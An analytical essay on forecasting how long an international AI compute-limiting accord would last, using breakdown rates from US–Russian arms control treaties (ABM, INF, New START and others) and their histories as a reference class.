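# Estimating how long AI accords will last: how much weight to give the breakdown of US–Russian arms control since 2000

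## Treaties, base rates and why the decade matters

Arms control treaties limit states' weapons, or the testing and deployment of them, and usually give each side some way to check the other's compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union made their first treaties on long-range nuclear arms in 1972, and Russia took the Soviet Union's place after 1991. Neither government withdrew from a major arms control treaty until 2002, when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on missile defences. The United States has since left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on mid-range ground-launched missiles and the Treaty on Open Skies, under which members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty that capped the two countries' long-range nuclear arsenals. New START expired on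 5 February 2026, leaving the United States with no bilateral arms control treaty with Russia for the first time in decades, as Masters and Baumgartner note in *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*.

Agreements between governments to limit artificial intelligence have almost no track record, so people estimating how long one would last often start from the record of nuclear agreements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes such an agreement and describes START, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, as "perhaps the closest international agreement" to its proposal.

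Suppose two governments sign an accord that caps the computing power either may use to train an AI system. What is the chance that it will still bind both of them in ten years? Forecasters usually advise starting with a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in past cases of the same kind, and then considering particulars such as who the leaders are, how friendly the summit was and what the text requires. The set of past cases is called the reference class. For the AI accord, it could be nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, or all treaties between all states, and these can give quite different starting points.

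### From a list of treaties to a survival chance

The breakdown rate is the number of breakdowns divided by the number of treaty-years, where a treaty-year is one treaty in force for one year. This works better than counting how many treaties failed, which gives a treaty that held for two years the same weight as one that held for thirty. A breakdown occurs when a party withdraws from a treaty, or suspends it, while the treaty should still bind that party. A treaty that reaches its agreed end date with no successor in force has lapsed rather than broken down.

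Three invented treaties, observed up to the start of 2026, are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Treaty | In force | What happened | Treaty-years | Breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2000–2012 | A party withdrew | 12 | 1 |
| B | 2005–2015 | Reached its agreed end date | 10 | 0 |
| C | 2008–now | Still in force | 18 | 0 |
| All | | | 40 | 1 |

One breakdown in 40 treaty-years is a rate of 0.025, or 2.5% a year. When the rate is this small, it is near enough the probability that a given treaty breaks down in a given year. (Statisticians call the rate the hazard.)

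To get from a yearly rate r to the chance of surviving t years, cut each year into n short slices. The chance of getting through one slice is about 1 − r/n. There are nt slices in t years, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − r/n) multiplied by itself nt times. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

S(t) = exp(−rt),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With r = 0.025 and t = 10 the result is exp(−0.25), or 78%. The half-life is the time at which the chance of survival has fallen to one half. Setting exp(−rt) equal to ½ and solving for t gives

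half-life = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r,

which is about 28 years here. Small changes in the rate matter a good deal. At 1% a year the ten-year chance is 90% and the half-life 69 years; at 5% they are 61% and 14 years; at 10%, 37% and 7 years.

Treaty C is still in force after 18 years, so the correct procedure is to count its years so far and no breakdown. Leaving it out until it ends would raise the rate to 1 in 22, or 4.5% a year, and lower the ten-year chance of survival to 63%, which is wrong because 18 years without a breakdown are evidence that breakdowns are uncommon. Treating C as though it had broken down today would be just as wrong. At rate r, the probability that a treaty is still standing after t years is exp(−rt); for a treaty that breaks down at t, the corresponding term is r·exp(−rt). The product of these terms over all the treaties on the list is r^d · exp(−rT), where d is the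 number of breakdowns and T is the total number of treaty-years. This product is largest when r is d/T, the same division as before. Treaty B is counted in the same way as C, since its end date merely cut the observation short.

If the record contains no breakdowns, the estimated rate is zero and the formula gives a 100% chance of survival for ever. That result isn't credible, because even at a true rate of 5% a year, 40 treaty-years would pass without a breakdown about one time in seven. The formula also assumes a constant rate, so that a treaty in its twentieth year is as likely to break down as one in its first. If the rate varies from year to year, the sum of the yearly rates replaces rt.

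The formula exp(−rt) accounts for breakdown but not expiry. If the AI accord had a five-year term, it would also have to be renewed after five years to last ten. With the 2.5% annual breakdown rate and an even chance of renewal, its chance of lasting the decade would fall from 78% to 39%.

### How a treaty stops binding

Most arms control treaties take effect only after ratification, the formal approval that in the United States requires two-thirds of the Senate, and some signed treaties never do. The United States and Russia signed START II in 1993, but it never entered into force, according to *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue by the Congressional Research Service. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) studied a database of 128 agreements and found that the gap between signing and ratifying was concentrated in a handful of them; 33 states have signed the Arms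 Trade Treaty without ratifying it. Some governments avoid ratification on purpose. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was made a political agreement to keep it out of the Senate, and the first Trump administration later withdrew US support for it. Treaty-years are counted from entry into force, so a forecast made at signing has to include the chance that the accord never takes effect.

Article XIV of New START covered most of the ways a treaty in force can end. The treaty was to last ten years, the parties could extend it by at most five, a later agreement could supersede it at any point, and either party could withdraw on three months' notice.

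Helfer's *Terminating Treaties*, a legal survey, defines withdrawal as one state ending its membership of a treaty on its own. Withdrawal terminates a two-party treaty, but a treaty with more parties normally continues among the remaining ones.

New START's withdrawal clause followed a standard arms control formula. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must give notice of withdrawal, which starts a waiting period, and state what the events were. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, as read into the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1963), already refers to extraordinary events and supreme interests and requires three months' notice. The drafters of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty copied this formula and added the duty to explain. According to *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating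 History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004), American negotiators insisted on a clause because they thought the Senate would not ratify the treaty without one, while the Soviet side thought it unnecessary because a sovereign state could always leave.

*Withdrawal Clauses In Disarmament Treaties* (Sims, 1999) finds three tests in the wording of these clauses. The event must be extraordinary, it must concern the treaty's subject, and it must be grave enough to have already jeopardized the country's supreme interests. These tests are demanding on paper, but the withdrawing state alone judges whether an event meets them. Multilateral arms control treaties have also generally required only three to six months' notice, while treaties in other fields usually require a year. Some treaties require even less justification. Under SORT, the 2002 US–Russian treaty on strategic warheads, either party could leave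 on three months' written notice without giving any reason (text in Outlook India).

The first uses of the formula suggest that it does little to restrain governments. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, examined the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the North Korean withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. He found neither government's reasons persuasive, saw no sign that the duty to explain had moderated either decision, and noted that neither state suffered for leaving. Helfer stresses that notice does have one legal effect: the departing state remains bound by every obligation until the notice period ends, and is answerable for any breach it commits before then.

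Many treaties have no exit clause. Helfer cites a study of 142 agreements in which 60% had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. When a treaty has no exit clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give twelve months' notice.

**Suspension.** A state that suspends a treaty stops performing it without leaving. Treaty law permits this when all the parties agree or in response to a serious breach by the other side. Article XIV of New START made no provision for suspension, but Russia announced one on 21 February 2023 (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called it "legally invalid" and held that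 Russia was still bound by all its obligations. A commentary in Lawfare agreed on the law and interpreted the suspension as a bid for leverage, with Moscow staying in the treaty so that it could offer to comply again in exchange for a change in US policy on Ukraine. New START therefore remained legally in force for almost three more years, but neither government could inspect the other's missiles under it. Legal survival matters little if the question is whether an AI accord will work in ten years, so suspension counts here as a breakdown.

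About two-thirds of the 146 treaties in another sample that Helfer cites had a finite term. Such a treaty expires without any breach or decision if the parties fail to agree on what comes next. New START lapsed this way after its ten-year term and its one extension.

The end of a treaty can be good news if another treaty replaces it. New START ended SORT on the day it took effect, almost two years before SORT was due to expire, and continued the limits on strategic warheads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, gives the example of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, whose rules passed into the agreement that set up the World Trade Organization. A replaced treaty counts as neither a breakdown nor a lapse. The same draft points out that treaties "of unlimited duration" also end, either because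 they are replaced or because withdrawals leave them without effect, as happened to the INF Treaty.

The remaining routes are rare. All the parties may agree to stop, performance may become impossible, or a treaty may simply fall into disuse.

### Why the decade might matter

The treaty-years in the nuclear record come from very different times, so a forecaster has to decide whether a treaty-year from 1985 should count as much as one from 2020 in estimating how long an AI accord will last. An era effect is a difference in the breakdown rate caused by the calendar period rather than by the treaties' age, content or parties. If treaties broke down after 2000 only because they were old, a new AI accord would be comparatively safe at first, but if the period itself was the cause, the accord would face the higher breakdown rate from its first day.

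The era weight turns this judgement into a number from 0 to 1, which states how much an older treaty-year counts against a recent one. With weight w on the older period, the rate is

r = (recent breakdowns + w × older breakdowns) / (recent treaty-years + w × older treaty-years).

Suppose, as an invented example, that there were no breakdowns in 40 treaty-years before 2000 and two in 40 since. If the earlier years count fully (w = 1), the breakdown rate is 2.5% a year and an accord has a 78% chance of lasting ten years. If only the recent years count (w = 0), the rate is 5% and the chance is 61%. If the earlier years get half weight (w = 0.5), the chance is 72%.

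The case for a low weight is that today's governments, not those of 1985, will keep or drop an AI accord. The Congressional Research Service says US–Russian arms control cooperation has "sharply deteriorated", and that the younger Bush's administration and the first Trump administration both doubted that formal treaties served American security. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) calls the wider pattern the "Great Expiry". It counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, followed mostly by dismantlement. Ahlström warned early on that letting states leave treaties without penalty might "lower the threshold" for later exits. The Centre's figures are weaker evidence of how long accords last than they look, because they mostly track how often governments make agreements, and a state can lose interest in new treaties while it keeps the old ones.

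But the recent breakdowns are few and related. Most involve the same two governments, and if Ahlström is right that one exit makes the next easier, several exits in a row provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The Cold War may also be the closer parallel, because it too was a contest between two rivals over a new and dangerous technology. That resemblance is one reason so many proposals for AI agreements borrow from treaties of that period such as INF and START, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) documents. But the Congressional Research Service also observes that Cold War agreements rarely made either side change its planned nuclear forces much. An AI accord that held back both countries' leading developers would require much more of each side, which would make it harder to keep.

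## Listing the agreements and counting their years in force

The list of US–Russian arms control agreements is short, so adding or dropping one entry can change the breakdown rate a lot. A forecaster should decide what belongs on the list before looking at how each agreement ended. A usable list includes only agreements that are legally binding, that limit weapons or let the parties monitor them, that have both Washington and Moscow as parties, and that have entered into force.

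### What the rules let in and keep out

The list includes agreements that bind the United States without the Senate vote that a treaty needs. For example, Congress approved the 1972 Interim Agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) by joint resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service. The list leaves out political commitments, such as the 1986 Stockholm Document on military exercises in Europe and the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles. It also leaves out the dialogue on reducing nuclear risks that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced on 19 November 2026. Their statement laid out no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Governments can let commitments like these fade without announcing that they have left, which makes their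 endings hard to date.

Under the rule about limiting or monitoring weapons, the list includes Open Skies, which monitors forces without capping them, and two treaties on the size of nuclear tests. It excludes crisis hotlines and similar arrangements, as well as agreements on the material inside warheads. In one of the agreements on material, in force from 2011, each country undertook to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. Russia suspended it in October 2016, so counting bomb material as arms would add a sixth breakdown to the five below. It would also add the 1993 agreement under which Russia sold the United States uranium from dismantled warheads, which ran its full twenty years.

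The rule that both governments be parties excludes the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which the United States never joined. Read literally, the rule also includes the big global treaties: the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Outer Space Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Seabed Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. All six are still in force, with both countries as parties. Counting them would add a little over 150 treaty-years to each of the periods before and after 2000 and cut the breakdown rate for the later period by more than half.

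There is a case for leaving out the global treaties. They mostly restrain third countries, or weapons that neither power much wants, so a US–Russian quarrel gives neither a strong reason to leave. Most forecasters have in mind an AI accord between two rivals over their own leading programmes. The list therefore includes only treaties that chiefly regulate forces between the two sides. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limits tanks, aircraft and other non-nuclear weapons, qualifies despite its many members because NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated it as blocs. Someone forecasting a near-universal AI convention should include the global treaties.

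The entry-into-force rule removes the most failures. SALT II, signed in 1979, and START II never took effect. Neither did the 1997 agreements on which missile defences the ABM Treaty covered, which President Clinton never sent to the Senate, or the 1999 revision of the CFE Treaty, which only Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan ratified. All four date from before 2000. The two later treaties on the list, SORT and New START, both took effect. So the rule improves the older period's record more than the recent one's. It also leaves out Russia's November 2023 revocation of its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because that treaty has never been in force.

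### The ten agreements

Ten agreements meet the criteria. The count of treaty-years for each one ends when the treaty expires, another treaty replaces it, or Washington or Moscow suspends it or completes a withdrawal, whichever comes first. Each treaty-year counts toward the period in which it fell, regardless of when the treaty was signed. The overall count stops on 5 February 2026, the day New START expired. Extending it to the end of 2026 would add less than two treaty-years.

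| Agreement | Entry into force | Count ends | How it ended | Treaty-years before 2000 | Treaty-years since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 3 Oct 1972 | 3 Oct 1977 | Lapse | 5.0 | 0 |
| ABM Treaty | 3 Oct 1972 | 13 June 2002 | Breakdown: US withdrew | 27.2 | 2.4 |
| INF Treaty | 1 June 1988 | 2 Feb 2019 | Breakdown: US suspended, then withdrew | 11.6 | 19.1 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 11 Dec 1990 | – | In force | 9.1 | 26.1 |
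| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 11 Dec 1990 | – | In force | 9.1 | 26.1 |
| CFE Treaty | 9 Nov 1992 | 12 Dec 2007 | Breakdown: Russia suspended | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| START I | 5 Dec 1994 | 5 Dec 2009 | Lapse | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| Open Skies | 1 Jan 2002 | 22 Nov 2020 | Breakdown: US withdrew | 0 | 18.9 |
| SORT | 1 June 2003 | 5 Feb 2011 | Replaced by New START | 0 | 7.7 |
| New START | 5 Feb 2011 | 21 Feb 2023 | Breakdown: Russia suspended | 0 | 12.0 |
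| **Total** | | | **5 breakdowns, all since 2000** | **74.2** | **130.2** |

The totals are calculated from exact days, so they can differ by a tenth of a year from the sum of the rounded entries. The 1972 dates come from TASS's *FACTBOX*, a chronology by the Russian state news agency.

There were no breakdowns in 74 treaty-years before 2000 and five in 130 treaty-years since. Both figures depend heavily on a few treaties. The ABM Treaty accounts for more than a third of the earlier treaty-years, and the ABM and INF treaties together account for just over half. The United States later left both, so much of the evidence that Cold War treaties were durable comes from the years before these two broke down.

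The two test treaties, which have barely constrained their parties, account for 52 of the 130 recent treaty-years. They cap the yield of underground explosions at 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, seven weeks before the treaties took effect, and in 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on American testing that later presidents have kept. A government has little reason to leave a treaty that restricts something it has already stopped doing. Without these two, the recent record is five breakdowns in 78 treaty-years.

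The test treaties are also easy to forget. When Masters and Baumgartner say that New START's expiry left no bilateral arms control treaty, they mean treaties that limit arsenals. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 catalogue still describes the United States as a party to both test treaties. They meet all four rules, so they stay in the table. Because they constrain both governments so little, it is sensible to run any later calculation both with and without them.

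Open Skies shows why a treaty's signing date is a poor guide to the era in which it was in force. Its members signed it in March 1992, in the hopeful months after the Soviet collapse, but Russia and Belarus did not ratify it until May 2001. All of its treaty-years therefore fall after 2000, in the period when treaties were breaking down.

### The failures of the older decades

The older column contains no breakdowns, but its agreements did not always go smoothly. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. It left the Soviet Union with 1,618 land-based launchers to the United States' 1,054, and allowed it more missile submarines as well. Congress objected to the imbalance and required equal limits in every later agreement. The freeze was meant to last five years while negotiators worked on a fuller treaty, but it expired in October 1977 with that treaty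 unfinished. The two governments agreed to keep observing it in the meantime, so their missile forces stayed within the limits even though the agreement had legally lapsed.

The fuller treaty was SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed on 18 June 1979. It would have limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the start of 1981. Some critics complained that these limits merely matched the forces both sides already had. Others argued that the Soviet Union's larger missiles would let it destroy all of America's land-based missiles in a first strike. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended whatever chance the treaty had of Senate approval, and Carter withdrew it from consideration.

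Each government nevertheless said it would respect the SALT II limits as long as the other did. Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, kept to this policy for most of his first six years in office. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations, and that November the Air Force exceeded one of them by fitting another bomber with cruise missiles. The United States had abandoned a working arms limit during the Cold War, but a table of treaties in force would omit this because SALT II never came into force.

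Even if SALT II had been ratified, its term would have run out at the end of 1985, five months before Reagan's announcement, so a forecaster would probably have recorded a lapse. The restraint that ended in 1986 was informal. If informal restraint counts as an agreement for SALT II, it has to count elsewhere too. The two sides observed the SALT I freeze after 1977, and in 1976 they said they would respect the 150-kiloton limit while the test treaties waited for ratification. Adding all of these years brings the older total to about 112 treaty-years with one breakdown, a rate of a little under 1% a year, compared with zero in the strict table. That is still well below the recent rate, so including the 1986 breakdown makes the contrast smaller but doesn't remove it.

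The test treaties failed less badly, since they eventually took effect. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, and a companion treaty on explosions for civil engineering followed in May 1976. The Senate held off until the two governments had added verification protocols in 1990, so the first treaty took effect more than sixteen years after it was signed and the second after fourteen and a half. A forecaster in 1975 should have predicted that the Threshold Test Ban Treaty would not be in force ten years later, but a breakdown rate would not have indicated this.

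Someone who remembers only the famous treaties of the period, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and START I, will count three successes and no failures up to 2000. This count is biased toward success because people remember treaties that stayed in force for decades and tend to forget those that died in a Senate committee.

Counting breaches would change the picture further. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, as its foreign minister admitted in 1989. Russia missed the CFE Treaty's November 1995 deadline for cutting its forces in the Caucasus and the north-west, and the other members responded by redrawing the zones in 1996. Neither episode counts as a breakdown, but they show that governments in the older period sometimes repaired or tolerated the kind of problem that later governments gave as a reason for leaving.

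### START I and SORT

START I nearly became another treaty that never took effect. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed it on 31 July 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved five months later. About 70% of the Soviet long-range weapons it covered were in Russia, and the rest were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Russia wanted to be the Soviet Union's only successor under the treaty, but the other three refused, and in May 1992 all four joined it alongside the United States. The Russian parliament then held up entry into force until the other three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine was the last to join. Its parliament approved the step only in November 1994, after Ukraine received security assurances from the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom. START I took effect on 5 December 1994, more than three years after it was signed.

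START I then worked as designed. Each side could deploy up to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, though the counting rules understated the number on bombers. Both finished their reductions on schedule in December 2001. They could have extended the treaty's fifteen-year term by five years, but neither wanted to keep it unchanged because some of the monitoring rules had begun to interfere with new weapons programmes. Russia preferred a new treaty with similar definitions and inspections, while George W. Bush's administration thought most of that detail unnecessary now that the two countries were no longer enemies. The Obama administration agreed to negotiate a full replacement, but the talks overran and START I expired on 5 December 2009.

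For the fourteen months between START I and New START, no treaty gave either government the right to inspect the other's long-range forces. SORT was in force during the gap and nominally covered the same warheads, but it had no verification provisions. The table therefore records START I as a lapse, though a soft one because New START soon restored inspections.

SORT shows why a treaty-year is a rough unit. Bush had intended to cut American warheads without any treaty, and he signed one in May 2002 only because Putin wanted a binding document. Its single limit required each side to have between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads by 31 December 2012, but the text did not define a strategic warhead. The deadline was also the last day of the treaty's term, and New START had replaced it by then, so the limit never applied while SORT was in force. Its 7.7 treaty-years without a breakdown are weak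 evidence of how well a demanding agreement would hold up, yet they count as much in the total as 7.7 years of the INF Treaty, under which the two sides destroyed about 2,600 missiles.

### When a breakdown happens

A withdrawal has one date for the notice and another for its legal effect, and a government may also stop performing its duties before the second date, or without giving notice at all. These dates are easy to confuse. The Congressional Research Service dates the Bush administration's announcement of its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty to June 2002 in one passage, but in another it correctly gives 13 December 2001 for the announcement and 13 June 2002 for the legal effect.

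The table treats a treaty as ending when a party suspended it or, if the party withdrew without suspending it first, when the withdrawal took legal effect. Two other conventions are just as easy to defend, and they change the recent count as follows.

| Date used for a breakdown | Breakdowns since 2000 | Treaty-years since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension, or legal effect if there was no earlier suspension | 5 | 130 |
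| Legal effect of withdrawal only | 4 | 150 |
| Notice of withdrawal only | 4 | 148 |

Dating a treaty's end by notice of withdrawal or by when withdrawal takes legal effect gives nearly the same result, because arms control treaties have short waiting periods. Dating it by suspension gives a very different result, and two treaties account for nearly all of the difference. Russia never gave notice of leaving New START, so under the legal conventions that treaty ran unbroken for fifteen years and then lapsed. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007 but did not formally withdraw until November 2023, so a legal count includes almost sixteen more years, in which Russia admitted no inspectors under the treaty and supplied none of the data it required. The recent rate is about 2.7% a year on the legal convention and 3.8% with suspensions.

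Which end date to use depends on the question. A lawyer asking whether a state could be held responsible for a breach needs the date the agreement legally ended. The date of notice suits questions about decisions, such as which president chose to leave. For estimating the working life of an AI accord, the date of suspension is still better. None of these conventions puts a breakdown before 2000, since the earliest notice was given in December 2001.

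Suspension dates can be misleading because governments sometimes stop carrying out an agreement before they say so. Both countries paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, months before it announced the suspension. Washington first accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014, years before that treaty was suspended. Dating breakdowns by conduct would be more accurate, but the parties dispute nearly every such date, whereas an announced suspension at least has a definite public date.

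### The agreements that survived

The two governments also made binding agreements to reduce the risk of war by accident or misunderstanding, none of which limits weapons. The oldest set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. An agreement of 30 September 1971 requires each side to warn the other of an accident that could lead to an unexplained nuclear detonation. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 sets rules for warships and aircraft operating close to one another. The two sides agreed in 1988 to give advance notice of long-range missile launches and in 1989 to do the same for major strategic exercises.

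Most of these still seem to be working in 2026. In June the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that the hotlines were functioning and that Russia had no intention of dismantling the arrangements on launches and exercises (TASS, *Russia says no intention to dismantle elements of strategic stability with US*). Two months later the United States and 40 other countries called on governments to give a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the appeal could not be meant for Russia, which already sends such notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis (Vedomosti, *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). *Садитесь, тройка!*, a Kommersant article about what was left after New START, reports that the 1971 agreement remains in force.

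The status of the Incidents at Sea Agreement is less clear. It renews automatically every three years unless a party gives notice, and neither government is known to have done so. It is therefore still legally in force, but that does not show how faithfully the two navies follow it. The 2026 assurances on the other agreements come from the Russian side. The clearest American commitment dates from 2023, when the State Department said it would keep sending launch and exercise notifications.

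Adding the five agreements would raise the treaty-years from 74 to 188 in the older column and from 130 to 261 in the recent one, without changing the number of breakdowns. The recent breakdown rate would therefore fall by half, to just under 2% a year, while the older rate would stay at zero. Including other agreements of this type, such as the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, would lower the recent rate a little more. A forecaster could make the post-2000 record look mild just by choosing to include these agreements.

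Agreements that set limits are better counted separately from hotlines and launch notices, because the two groups are evidence on different questions. Hotlines and launch notices require little of either side, and each side gains from the other's participation even when relations are bad, perhaps most of all then. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, it promised in the same announcement to keep exchanging launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported that on the day New START expired, the two countries agreed to reopen the high-level military dialogue they had broken off in 2021. Both kinds of agreement faced the same bad relations and sceptical governments, so conditions since 2000 cannot by themselves explain why the limits failed. An AI accord that only required the parties to report dangerous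 incidents to each other would belong with the hotlines and launch notices, while one that capped computing power would belong with the ten treaties in the table.

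## The ABM and INF treaties: two American withdrawals by notice

The United States ended the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019 by giving formal notice. Neither treaty had an end date, and Article XV of each, in almost identical wording, let a party leave on six months' notice. The George W. Bush administration left the ABM Treaty because it wanted missile defences that the treaty banned. The first Trump administration left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

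### Why both sides gave up missile defences

The ABM Treaty stopped each side from defending its whole territory against the other's long-range missiles. The reasoning was that if one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more so that enough got through, and the first would then add interceptors. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that many officials of the time thought neither side would cap its missiles while the other could build widespread defences. This is why the treaty was paired with the SALT I freeze on launchers.

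Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. A government that had them might think it could destroy most of the enemy's missiles in a first strike and intercept the few fired in return. The enemy, knowing this, might fire before losing its missiles. *National Missile Defense* (Woolf, 2002), a study of the Russian reaction to American plans, shows that Russian officials were still making this argument almost thirty years later.

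The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed each side two small sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each side could place early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States shut down its own site, in North Dakota, in 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so for some years the treaty did not stop it from doing anything it wanted to do.

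### Strains from 1983 to 2000

In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on a shield against Soviet missiles that would rely partly on weapons in space. In October 1985 his officials proposed a "broad interpretation" of the ABM treaty. Article II describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The officials argued that this covered only the technology of 1972, so the United States could test lasers and other new devices in space and would need to consult Moscow only before deploying them. Critics, including some of the treaty's American negotiators, replied that the word "currently" meant the list gave only examples, so the treaty covered newer technology too. They added that its separate rule on new technology applied only to the fixed sites it allowed. Reagan claimed the legal right to the broad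 reading but kept the programme within the critics' narrower one. Congress then withheld money for tests that went further, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

Meanwhile the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. In 1983 American intelligence spotted a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking satellites. The Reagan administration called it a violation and later said it would conclude no new treaty on long-range arms until the matter was settled. The Soviet government agreed in 1989 to dismantle the radar. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout those six years, although it had good evidence of a breach and, for most of that time, a president who wanted the kind of missile defence the treaty banned.

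When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, some in Congress argued that the ABM Treaty had lapsed with it. The Gulf War that year gave Washington a new reason to want missile defences, because Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scuds at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia. The treaty did not limit defences against short-range missiles, but it forbade giving those defences the ability to stop long-range missiles, and it drew no clear line between the two. Negotiations on that line began in 1993 and ended in September 1997 with the demarcation agreements. These allowed defences with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second, as long as nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors faced the same test limits and a ban on basing in space, but each government still had to judge for itself whether they complied.

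Russia had wanted strict limits because it feared that Washington would turn these defences against Russian missiles. Critics in Congress feared that the United States would hold back good systems to avoid disputes over compliance. An AI accord that capped computing power would need a similar line between permitted and forbidden work, and would face similar complaints that the line was too loose or too strict.

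In August 1998 North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The following July Clinton signed the National Missile Defense Act, which made it American policy to deploy a national defence against limited missile attack as soon as technology allowed. The Senate had passed its version 97 to 3. The act did not mention the ABM Treaty, but carrying it out would have required amending or leaving the treaty, whose first article forbids a defence of national territory. Clinton tried to amend the treaty. Woolf describes his plan as 100 interceptors in Alaska to defend against an attack of perhaps 20 missiles. Russia refused every change. On 1 September 2000, after interceptors had missed their targets in two of three tests, Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

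### The notice of December 2001

George W. Bush wanted a layered defence on land, at sea and possibly in space, which modest amendments to the treaty would not have permitted. His defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, called the treaty "ancient history". In talks that began in August 2001, Washington proposed to Moscow that both countries set the treaty aside or withdraw together. Russia wanted to keep some form of the treaty and, according to reports that Woolf cites, may have been willing to relax the testing rules. She judges that this offer might have worked with Clinton. Russian officials had apparently never believed that Clinton would withdraw, which may have made them reluctant to bargain when a deal was still possible.

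Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, and it took effect on 13 June 2002. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the diplomatic note. In it, the administration cited two developments as the extraordinary events justifying withdrawal: "state and non-state entities" were trying to acquire weapons of mass destruction, and a number of states were developing long-range missiles. It concluded that the United States had to develop, test and deploy defences of its national territory. In his speech on the day he gave notice, Bush also referred to the September 11 attacks three months earlier.

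The Bush administration did not accuse Russia of any breach when it gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. It had no significant breach to allege, since the Krasnoyarsk radar had been dismantled, and the exit clause did not require one. An accusation would also have undercut Bush's argument that the treaty was a product of a hostility that had ended. The withdrawal note described relations with Russia as "cooperative rather than adversarial". Bush was also seeking Putin's agreement to cuts in long-range warheads, which the two signed as SORT five months later.

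The ground he did give was weak on timing. The exit clause applies only once supreme interests have already been jeopardized, and in 2001 none of the countries that worried Washington had a missile that could reach the American mainland. North Korea first tested one of intercontinental range in July 2017. Ahlström therefore had reason to find the justification unpersuasive. But defences take many years to build, and the treaty banned much of the testing as well as the deployment.

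### Russia's reply and the end of START II

Russian officials had warned for several years that an American exit would bring down other treaties. In a June 2000 interview, Putin said that the agreement on intermediate-range missiles was among those at risk. When the notice came, his response was mild. In a statement circulated at the United Nations, he called the decision "mistaken" but said that it did not threaten Russia, which had long had the means to get its missiles past a defence (Lavrov, 2001, *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*). The Russian parliament was harsher, voting 326 to 3 for a non-binding resolution that called the withdrawal destabilising, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

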